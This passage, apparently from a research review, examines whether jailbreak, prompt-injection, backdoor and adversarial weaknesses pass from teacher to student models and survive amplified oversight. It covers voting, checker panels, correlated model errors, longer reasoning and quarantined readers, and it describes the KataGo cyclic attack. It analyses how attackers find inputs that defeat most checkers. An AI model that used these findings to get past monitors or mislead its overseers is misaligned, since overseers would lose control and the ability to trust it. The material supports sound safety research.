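More direct evidence comes from *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model past its safety training. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models fine-tuned from the same network. The researchers used the original network's internal activity to predict whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned model they had not yet examined, and they were right roughly 75% of the time or more.

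In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 openly available models using 10,329 adversarial inputs. They judged two models similar if both treated the same harmless questions as closely related. Among the 380 ordered pairs, strong jailbreaks carried over more predictably when the models were similar, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Similar models may share training data as well as a starting network, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

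Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by distillation. They trained each of three students on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on the student's own refusals of harmful ones. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked well on the trained students succeeded more often on their teachers than jailbreaks found before the training.

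This evidence is indirect because inheritance runs the other way, from teacher to student. The study also compared the distilled student with the same student before distillation, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from extra training in general. Still, the models came to share more weaknesses even though the training data contained no teacher answers to harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues distilled a model into a smaller one from the same family, their similarity hardly changed. Successive generations in a loop will probably belong to one family, so much of the overlap may exist before any copying begins.

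### More than one copy

Very few experiments follow an exploitable input through several rounds of copying. The studies of backdoors, jailbreaks and unlearning described here each test only one round. The ReSAIL experiments repeated the cycle three times, but they measured general competence and tested no attacks.

Multiplying the single-step rates doesn't show how much of a weakness survives repeated copying, because each rate measures how often a model responds to one trigger, not the share of weaknesses that pass. Over ten copies, multiplying would leave less than half a percent at a rate of 57% and about 31% at a rate of 89%. But in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the teachers' own triggers worked at least 85% of the time, so a student at 89% had lost nothing measurable, and its successor might lose nothing either.

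If a weakness needs a certain amount of exposure to take hold, as the image triggers did, a partly faded one might disappear completely in the next copy, while a slightly stronger one recovers. Tang and colleagues also found that their smallest model passed its animal preference to larger related models but acquired little from them. Distilling into a larger model each time might therefore pass on more than tests between models of equal size suggest, though nobody has tried this with a vulnerability.

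### What developers can change

How much a student model inherits a weakness from its teacher depends on the kind of weakness. Students readily copy mistakes the teacher makes on the training questions, and some of its broad tendencies. They usually don't inherit a rare trigger that never appears in those questions, especially when they learn from text the teacher has generated. Vulnerability to small alterations in images is an intermediate case, because students share many of these weaknesses with their teachers but would have had most of them anyway.

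Developers could reduce inheritance by training each model on its predecessor's finished answers instead of its output probabilities, and by starting each generation from a fresh network. But models often learn useful skills better from probabilities, and few developers would want to pretrain a large model again for every round. A fresh start also doesn't prevent weaknesses that any model would learn from the same data.

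Choosing the training questions is harder. If developers leave out every question that contains a suspicious phrase, the new model is less likely to copy the overseer's mistake, but it also cannot learn from an overseer that handles the phrase well. Work on robust classifiers suggests that models need such training to become resistant. If developers include the phrase, the new model learns to handle it as the overseer does, which helps only if the overseer avoids the mistakes of the copies it consults.

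## Whether an amplified overseer escapes its helpers' weaknesses

An overseer can let its copies vote, let each reason for longer, show each only part of the input, or replace some copies with models from other developers. Any of these might lower s, the share of weaknesses that attackers can still exploit in the amplified overseer. But most experiments give only indirect evidence about s, because they measure how often models make the same mistake or how often an attack succeeds after some change to the system.

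### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano's method for reliability amplification draws three agents from the same model. They discuss the task, and each proposes an action. Each then marks the proposals it approves of, and the group takes the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

Suppose each agent goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that at least two go wrong is

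3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³,

which is about 3ε² when ε is small. If ε is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%. Christiano treats these cases as lost. Far more often, about 2.9% of the time, exactly one agent goes wrong, and the result depends on how the other two vote.

If those two can't tell good proposals from bad, the group is effectively picking at random, so it takes the bad proposal a third of the time and the overall failure rate is back at 1%. If they let the bad proposal through one time in ten, the rate is about 0.32%. The rate reaches 0.03% only if they always reject the bad proposal. Christiano therefore needs good agents to recognise good proposals at least somewhat better than chance, and hopes that repeating the procedure can turn a small advantage into a large one.

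Counting identical answers wouldn't work, because many tasks have more than one good answer. Christiano imagines a task with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks at random. Three good agents will usually propose three different answers. If they can't recognise one another's answers as good, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

The agents also need similar abilities. With three agents, the chance that at least one is bad is about 3ε. A bad agent no cleverer than the others gains little from the discussion, but a much cleverer one could win the argument nearly every time, and the vote would then raise the failure rate from ε towards 3ε. Copies of one model should usually meet this condition, though a panel that mixes strong and weak models might not.

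Long tasks are harder because the agents' first steps may belong to different plans. Once the group has chosen a step, only the agent that proposed it knows what should come next, and if that agent fails later, the others can't take over. Christiano proposes that the agents work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

Where the votes take place also matters. In CeSIA's example of ten decisions that each fail 1% of the time, voting on every decision lowers the failure rate of the whole process to 0.3%. Running the whole process three times and voting on the results lowers it only to 2.6%, because each run fails 9.6% of the time.

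Voting uses up time that the agents could have spent on the task, so it costs some ability. Suppose a round of ordinary amplification adds Δ′ to the group's ability but makes failures R′ times as common, while a round of voting makes failures R times rarer and costs Δ in ability. It takes log R′/log R rounds of voting to undo the harm from one round of amplification, so the combination makes progress if

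Δ′ > Δ × (log R′/log R).

If amplification makes failures 10 times as common and voting makes them 30 times rarer, amplification has to add more than about two-thirds of the capability that a vote loses for the combination to increase capability without making failures more common. Christiano thought this condition was plausible but not certain.

### Inputs that mislead most copies

These gains depend on failures being independent and fairly rare. Voting lowers accuracy on an input that misleads most copies. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) proves that, as the group grows without bound, accuracy comes to depend only on how deceptive the question is.

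The effect is easy to find on ordinary questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) collected 64 answers from each of two small models to 198 graduate-level science questions. Choosing the most common answer instead of a single one made a correct result less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because accuracy rose sharply on a few questions, so the average alone hides the harm from voting.

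Even if voting reduces errors on average, attackers can search for an input that misleads more than half of the copies, and the majority will then give the wrong answer. Approval voting has the same problem, since a copy that accepts a bogus argument about accounting rules will also approve proposals based on it.

Repeating an attack helps show whether its successes come from chance or from a consistent vulnerability. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Against one of OpenAI's models at its low reasoning setting, a single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded 48.4% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten would have succeeded about 88% of the time. Some tasks must therefore have been much easier to attack than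 others, and a vote among helpers would help least on the tasks that were easiest to attack.

### Identical checkers with an approval threshold

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a scheme close to approval voting. One model writes an answer, and n identical checkers judge it separately. If fewer than k approve, the model writes new answers until one passes.

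Let b be the share of first answers that are bad, and let p_b and p_g be the chances that a bad and a good answer get at least k approvals. The share of bad answers among those that pass is

b p_b / (b p_b + (1 − b) p_g).

Checkers therefore help whenever they are more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one. In one test, a user pressed a model to change its correct solution to a maths problem, and the model ended up with a wrong answer 62% of the time. With six checkers, the failure rate was 15.6%. In the other test, a customer tried to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Failures fell from 22% to 3.2%. (Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals, but their formula produces the failure rates they predicted only with a threshold of three.)

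Majority voting on the maths problem would have made the results worse because most of the first answers were wrong. The checkers could still help because judging answers was easier than resisting the pressure. They approved 73% of the correct answers and only 21% of the wrong ones.

Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as more resources go to checkers, provided that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. If some bad answer is more convincing to the checkers than every good answer, stricter thresholds eventually filter out everything except that bad answer. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that the most approved answer is safe when the number of possible answers is huge.

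Their tests used one maths problem and one attack on the password, and nobody adapted the attack to get past the checkers. The condition is much harder to meet in a loop that rewards a model for approval, because training then searches for whatever answer the checkers rate highest. The condition would also fail in the transit example if every checker trusted figures marked "independently audited".

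### Panels of different models

An overseer could try to avoid shared mistakes by consulting models from different companies. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the benefit of independent failures with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincide perfectly, which is no better than using one safeguard.

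Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. This is a problem for a loop meant to produce ever more capable models, because a panel of them could become less diverse with each generation.

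Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from its size. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another on 1,000 items, each of which 100 people had already labelled. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

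The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the one most people gave, and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results in a field with clearer answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

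A vote among models can't produce an answer that none of them gives. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this limits any method that selects one of the models' answers. Such a method can't be right more than 1 − β of the time, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Among 67 models from 21 providers, β was 5.2% on a set of open-ended maths problems. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Testing models two at a time can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems that all 67 models got wrong, but an attacker would look for exactly such problems.

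Diversity does help a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the benefit is so small. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept a fifth of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both will accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found about that difference in correlation between same-family and cross-family pairs, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Shared acceptance of false claims was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher across families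 than within them. A more accurate checker would usually help more than one that is less similar to the model it checks.

Choosing the members carefully also gives modest gains. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers on all ten question sets. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on a very hard exam. On that exam, the diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers, so the drop in wrong answers came mainly from failing to agree. That could still be useful to an overseer, which can treat disagreement as a warning but would get no warning from a confident shared mistake.

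Most of these studies count ordinary mistakes, not mistakes caused by an attacker. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that committees of model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, resist prompt injection better than single judges. It also proves that a majority vote withstands a set of altered inputs if most members keep the same correct verdict on all of them, so the committee is protected from weaknesses that only a minority of members have. The proof does not cover attacks that work on most members, which matter most when the members are copies of one model.

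### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons for longer can check its first reaction before it answers, much as an overseer might consult another copy of itself. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two of OpenAI's early reasoning models could think, without training them specifically against the attacks. When the task had a clear rule, such as solving a sum and ignoring certain text, attacks usually succeeded less often the longer the models reasoned, and the success rate approached zero in many settings.

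Longer reasoning didn't have this effect when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules. An attacker could reword a harmful request until the answer seemed acceptable, and more reasoning did not resolve the ambiguity. Much of what an overseer has to judge, such as the choice between two transit systems, is similarly ambiguous.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack one model at five levels of reasoning without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. That is roughly the doubling of difficulty that Christiano wants from each round of security amplification, but it took the full range of settings, and the three middle levels hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts. The doubling would also help later rounds little unless the next model learned to be equally resistant without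 the extra reasoning.

A second part of the test comes closer to measuring s. The researchers tested each level against the attacks that had worked at the other four. These attacks succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level, where the model had no extra time to think, and 19% at the highest. This suggests that the additional reasoning stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Concluding from the 19% alone that long reasoning removes four-fifths of the weaknesses would overstate its effect, because nearly two-thirds of the attacks also failed at the lowest level, so many of them must have been fragile to begin with.

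Later results are mixed. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 openly available models. One resisted about 35% of prompt injections with very short reasoning and 75% with very long reasoning. The prompts told the models to ignore instructions in the data, so longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to apply that rule. Resistance to openly harmful requests hardly changed. In *Climbing the Hill*, going from low to high reasoning effort cut the success rate of a single attempt only from 19.4% to 17.6%.

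Sometimes more reasoning makes attacks more successful. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found this in nearly every setting for one commercial model. HackerNoon reports that Anthropic saw the same effect in one set of tests of Claude Opus 4.6, where attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with extended reasoning and 14.8% without it. This is probably because reasoning also makes a model better at following complicated instructions, including the attacker's. In some of OpenAI's experiments, a little extra reasoning helped the attack, and only much more reasoning defeated it.

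*Thought-Transfer* (2026) provides the closest test of a weakness learned in training. A trained-in habit of inserting advertisements persisted about 80% of the time however long the model reasoned. A planted misconception appeared less often with moderate reasoning but returned when the model reasoned for longer. These results add to the doubt about whether a group can catch its own mistakes by reviewing its reasoning.

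### What each copy sees

In an amplified overseer, the copies read one another's messages. Wu and colleagues also checked whether an injected instruction or other forbidden text appeared anywhere in a model's reasoning, even if the final answer was fine. Longer reasoning gives such text more chances to appear. In one model, the share of prompt injections that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer.

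The final answers generally became safer over the same range, so a copy can resist an attack in its final answer and still leave harmful text in its notes. If it passes those notes on, the next copy has to resist the attack again, perhaps with less time to think. This result measures exposure within one model, not spread between agents. It suggests that copies should send each other conclusions without the reasoning behind them, although a checker then has less to examine.

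In Watts and Sokol's maths test, the checkers saw the problem and the final answer but not the user's insistence on a wrong one, so the pressure that had changed the first model's answer could not affect them. In the password test, the checkers did read the attack. The checkers approved about a fifth of the bad answers in both tests, but the tasks and models differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much hiding the pressure helped.

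Developers can apply the same principle more strictly to an agent that handles untrusted documents. One model plans the work from the user's request and never reads the documents. A second, quarantined model reads them but can't act, and an ordinary program accepts its reply only in a fixed form, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer. An instruction hidden in a contractor's proposal may fool the quarantined model, but it can't reach the planning model as an instruction.

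This resembles meta-execution in that one copy works with labels for material it hasn't read, but the protection is much weaker. The quarantined model still reads whole passages. If the words "independently audited" lead it to report a very low cost, the figure passes through because it has the right form. Quarantine limits what an attacker can make the system do, but it doesn't make the quarantined model any harder to mislead. To get closer to security amplification, the system would have to split the proposal further, so that the copy judging the price never saw the claim about the audit.

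Splitting also makes the system less capable, because the planner must decide what to ask before anyone has read the document. If page 40 of the proposal excludes trains from the price and no question covers that, the planner never receives that information. Letting the reader add free-form remarks would solve this problem but reopen the channel that the quarantine had closed.

A system that divides a task can escape the limit Chen describes, because it builds an answer instead of selecting one. Every copy might misjudge the total cost of a rail proposal when asked directly, but a group that estimates track, stations and trains separately could get it right. This works only if the copies' shared mistake concerns the whole question and not one of the parts.

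Dividing a question also allows cross-checks. An overseer could ask one copy whether design A costs more than design B and another whether B costs more than A, wording the questions so that exactly one answer must be yes. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models each accept both claims, both have made a mistake. After correction for the models' general tendency to say yes, these contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset and models.

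In the remaining shared errors, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks exactly like agreement on the truth. A misleading phrase could easily cause this. If it makes design B seem cheap, the copies will accept that A costs more and reject that B does. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out shared errors from the models' internal activity. When it compared a false claim and a true claim that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar types of question, but only 64% to 66% on unfamiliar ones.

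### Which weaknesses amplification removes

Voting among copies of one model mainly averages out random errors. An approval threshold helps more when judging an answer is easier than producing it, and a mixed panel can remove weaknesses that only a minority of its members have. Longer reasoning helps most when a model already has a clear rule but fails to apply it. Of these methods, only hiding part of the input can stop a weakness that every copy shares and none can recognise, and it works only if the system keeps the harmful part from the copy that would react to it.

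Amplification could greatly reduce the simple count of weaknesses even if it removes only some of them. Suppose distillation copies 90% of the overseer's weaknesses, training adds two in each generation, and amplification adds none. The count settles at 20 if amplification removes nothing and at about 3.6 if it removes half, the proportion suggested by OpenAI's test of old attacks at the highest reasoning level.

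But attackers can also search for new attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, reasoning at length and in private, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% when the attacker had the full budget. VentureBeat similarly reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 used a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

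## Tests of the whole loop in a small amplification system and in Go programs

Very few researchers have repeated amplification and distillation together and then looked for weaknesses in the result. One small project did this with Christiano's system. Much more evidence comes from Go programs, which train in a similar loop and have faced determined attackers.

### An unreliable overseer

In 2020, Richard Möhn, with funding and advice from Christiano, made the overseer in the 2018 amplification system fail sometimes. He wanted to know when the loop makes failures more or less common, and so whether developers need a separate step for reliability amplification. He used a tiny model and easy tasks. In one task, the model received a rule that sends each number in a list to another number, and had to work out where a given number ends up after many applications of the rule. A natural way to split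 this question is to ask one copy of the model which number the rule reaches after half the applications, then ask another copy to continue from there.

The distilled model learned to be more reliable than the overseer that trained it. Möhn found this encouraging but made no large claims for the experiments. The other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his mistakes. He had planned to repeat the tests with reinforcement learning, but left alignment research that year.

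The result is easy to explain if the overseer's failures are random. Suppose a question has 64 possible answers, and the overseer gives the right one 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Each wrong answer appears about 0.16% of the time, so a model that learns the most common answer will be right. The model would still be right if the overseer failed 90% of the time, since the right answer would appear in 10% of cases and each wrong one in about 1.4%. But if the overseer makes the same mistake every time a particular number comes up, that mistake is the most common answer to those questions, and the model learns it. Möhn's result is therefore little evidence about vulnerabilities.

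Even with random failures, a model can beat its overseer and still not be reliable enough. Suppose the overseer fails by itself with probability f, and also fails whenever one of its N calls to the model does. If distillation keeps a fraction r of the overseer's failures, and failures are rare, the model's failure rate settles at about

rf/(1 − rN),

provided that rN is below 1. With f = 5% and two calls, the rate is about 0.6% if r is 0.1 and 10% if r is 0.4. If r is 0.6, the model is more reliable than its overseer in every generation, but failures become more common from one generation to the next.

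### How Go programs repeat the two steps

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program when researchers began attacking it, learns by playing against itself, using a training method like AlphaZero's.

KataGo's network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. The network then trains to predict the search's choices, and the improved network guides the next search. Search corresponds to amplification because it runs the network many times to reach a better decision. Training the network on the search's choices corresponds to distillation.

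The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. When it is the program's turn at position x, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + απ(c)√(S(x) − 1)/(1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average of the network's estimates for the positions already examined after move c, and π(c) is the probability the network gives to that move. S is the number of positions examined so far from a given point onwards, and α controls how widely the search explores. When the search ends, the program favours the move it examined most. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, the number of positions the program examines per move.

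This formula uses the network's judgement twice, so a mistake in the network can also mislead the search. Suppose only one move saves the program, the network gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and its starting value is 0.1 below the favourite move's total score. With α = 1, the search examines about 10,000 positions before it tries that move. It may then misjudge the positions that follow, because the same network evaluates them.

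Go has an external check that iterated amplification lacks. KataGo's network is trained on the results of finished games to predict who will win, and the rules determine those results regardless of the network's predictions. An overseer choosing between two transit systems has no such check. A Go search also follows fixed rules, so an error in one part of it can't produce a persuasive message that misleads the rest. Both differences should make weaknesses less likely to persist in Go than in Christiano's loop, but the results correct only mistakes that come up in the games KataGo plays.

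### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could make only legal moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing its turn when the rules would award the game to the attacker. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

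The rule also created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a corner loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass. The rule kept the protected version from passing and forced it to make the losing move. Another attacker learned to set up these positions, but it lost to the version without the rule.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version. It found the *cyclic attack*, which lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the empty points next to the ring more than once as information travels around it, and so greatly overestimates the group's safety.

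The cyclic attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and it also beat the version with the passing rule. Amateurs can beat the attacker, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo, which beats the best human players.

The attacker also won some games against two other very strong programs it had never trained against, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was still planning its moves as if it faced KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records. The researcher beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move without a computer's help, and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else. Other people used the method to beat several more programs.

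### What search removes

Giving KataGo more search made the cyclic attack less successful, but didn't stop it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games tested | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at around 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

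Search did correct many individual mistakes. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to escape a cyclic attack. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But after training against opponents that searched more, the attacker set traps that took longer to close. The average time between KataGo's last chance to escape and the capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move at a billion visits.

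How much resistance search provides therefore depends on when the attacker trains. An estimate of s, the share of weaknesses that survive amplification, will probably be too low if it is based on attacks built for a weaker system.

Search was much better at stopping the passing trick, and a small amount of this amplification removed nearly all of the weakness. The attacker using this trick won every test game against KataGo without search, but only 15.3% when KataGo used 8 visits. When it modeled KataGo's search more accurately, it won 87.8% at 8 visits and 8% at 16, and at 32 or more it could no longer exploit KataGo. The attacker had trained only against opponents without search, so one trained against search might do better.

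Distillation didn't pass that protection on to the network. In the later stages of its training, KataGo's full searches used 1,500 visits per move, far more than it needed to resist this attacker. The network was trained to imitate those searches, but it still lost to the attacker 99.9% of the time when it played without search. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attacker's games are very different from the ones KataGo plays against itself. If so, the training data never included examples of the search countering this attack.

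Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, tested search in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game in which players can't see each other's hands. The champion program, ByteRL, doesn't search. Rubin trained a network to imitate the second-place program, then added a search that samples the cards an opponent might hold, tries out plans for the whole turn, and averages the network's estimates of the results. The network beat ByteRL in 26.8% of games without search and 51.35% with it.

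Rubin also trained attackers to exploit each program. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL, 61.9% against a searching program that sampled 16 possible sets of hidden cards, and 69.3% against one that sampled 64. Both searching programs were harder to exploit than ByteRL, but the one that sampled 64 sets was easier to exploit than the one that sampled 16.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because Rubin did not train an attacker against the imitating network without search. Some of the difference could come from the network itself. The attacked programs also searched less than the competition's time limit would allow. And Rubin did not train a new network on the search results, so the experiment tests one round of amplification but not the distillation that would follow.

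### The weakness across KataGo's history

KataGo's developers publish networks saved throughout its training, so researchers can test whether an attack on one version works on others. Wang and colleagues compared the latest network at the time with one from about a quarter of the way through training and another from much earlier. The final cyclic attacker did well against the two later networks but not the earliest, and attacks that beat the earliest didn't transfer well to the later two.

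The passing attack was even more specific to the network it was trained against. As the attacker trained against the latest network, its win rate against the quarter-way network fell to about 22%. Wang and colleagues conclude that each version has some weaknesses of its own.

Other weaknesses faded during training. Without search or the passing rule, the network from a quarter of the way through training lost every game to attackers that played random moves or kept to the edge of the board. The latest network did much better, although the edge attacker still beat it 45% of the time when KataGo moved first.

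A program can survive an attack without having learned to defend against it. An expert who studied the games found that the earliest network probably survived some traps by accident. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them saved the group under attack. Later networks played for more points and left the group exposed. Better play in ordinary games may therefore have made this attack easier.

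The misjudgement behind the cyclic attack was more persistent. The researchers built pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a complete ring in one and a broken ring in the other. The difference hardly affected the state of the game, but many saved versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

None of this gives a value for c, the share of the overseer's weaknesses that distillation copies. The saved networks differ in size and in the games they trained on, and a win rate measures how well one attack works, not how many weaknesses two versions share. But the history shows that some weaknesses disappeared as KataGo improved, while the trouble with rings lasted for much of its training.

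From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from cyclic positions he had hand-picked. Five months later, the original attacker won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games against KataGo with search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

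This new attack still captured a ring of stones, but its win rate against the older KataGo network fell from 97.3% to 56%. The two networks evidently shared a broad weakness but did not fail in exactly the same positions.

Later versions of KataGo trained on more cyclic positions but remained vulnerable. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) built a cyclic attacker that beat KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. After Wu added examples of this attack to the training, another attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network, the newest official one they tested.

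They also found a different kind of attack on the 2023 network. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attacker won 91% of games this way when KataGo used 512 visits, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. This result doesn't show whether training had recently introduced the weakness or it had gone undiscovered for years.

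### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also ran a longer contest, starting from the KataGo network that the original cyclic attacker had beaten. In each round, they trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. They repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

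Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on. It also kept its defences against earlier attackers, probably because games from every previous round remained in its training data. Yet the ninth attacker beat the ninth version of KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker and its predecessors took 26% as much compute as KataGo's whole training.

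All nine attackers used rings of stones, but varied the size and position of the ring and especially the attacker's own small group inside it. People see these as minor variations that are equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one variation didn't reliably work on the next.

The ninth attacker could also beat every earlier version of KataGo, even when those versions searched extensively. This suggests that the weakness it used was present from the start and survived every round, though the evidence isn't conclusive because the attacker may have played differently against different versions. Each round started with the previous network and adjusted its weights, so an old weakness could remain without KataGo having to relearn it.

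In the simple count, one round of this defence removes a few weaknesses and leaves close variants of them in place. A developer who kept a list of repaired attacks would see it grow every round, and none of those attacks would work again. But the list would give little idea of how many variants remained.

Tseng and colleagues also tested the final version against an attacker that hadn't taken part in the contest. They started it from an early attacker that didn't use rings, but it still learned a cyclic attack. Its training took less than 5% as much computing as KataGo's. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another new attacker also failed against extensive search. The original KataGo was much easier to beat with that much search, so the nine rounds made attacks harder.

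Training the attackers in the contest took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. This limits how many variations KataGo can practise against, even though it learns to resist each one quite quickly. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing, including Christiano's relaxed adversarial training, and for ways to make a defence against one variation work on others.

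### A program with no teacher in common

If several Go programs have the same weakness, one might have passed it to another, or the same cause might have produced it in each. KataGo's developer had suggested a possible common cause in the convolutional networks that KataGo and most similar programs use. These networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of points, so they might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings.

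To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. Earlier researchers had trained transformers on games by people or convolutional programs, so those transformers could have inherited the players' mistakes. The new program learned only from games that transformers had played against themselves. The researchers estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

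The program had the same problem with rings. The original cyclic attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. An attacker that started with the cyclic strategy and trained further won 78% at 65,536 visits, but it isn't surprising that this attacker kept using rings. The 2.5%, though small, is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the 78%, because such a poor player should almost never beat a program of that strength by ordinary play.

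The transformer program is a control for inheritance, because it developed the flaw without a teacher that had it. The result also rules out convolutional networks as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is training by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does, or something more general about neural networks.

A common cause doesn't rule out inheritance within each program. The transformer may have learned the mistake early in its own training and kept it, because its searches relied on a network that misjudged rings and later networks learned from those searches. Or each stage of training may have produced the mistake anew. Either way, training a new design from scratch did not prevent the weakness.

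### Mistakes that the loop doesn't correct

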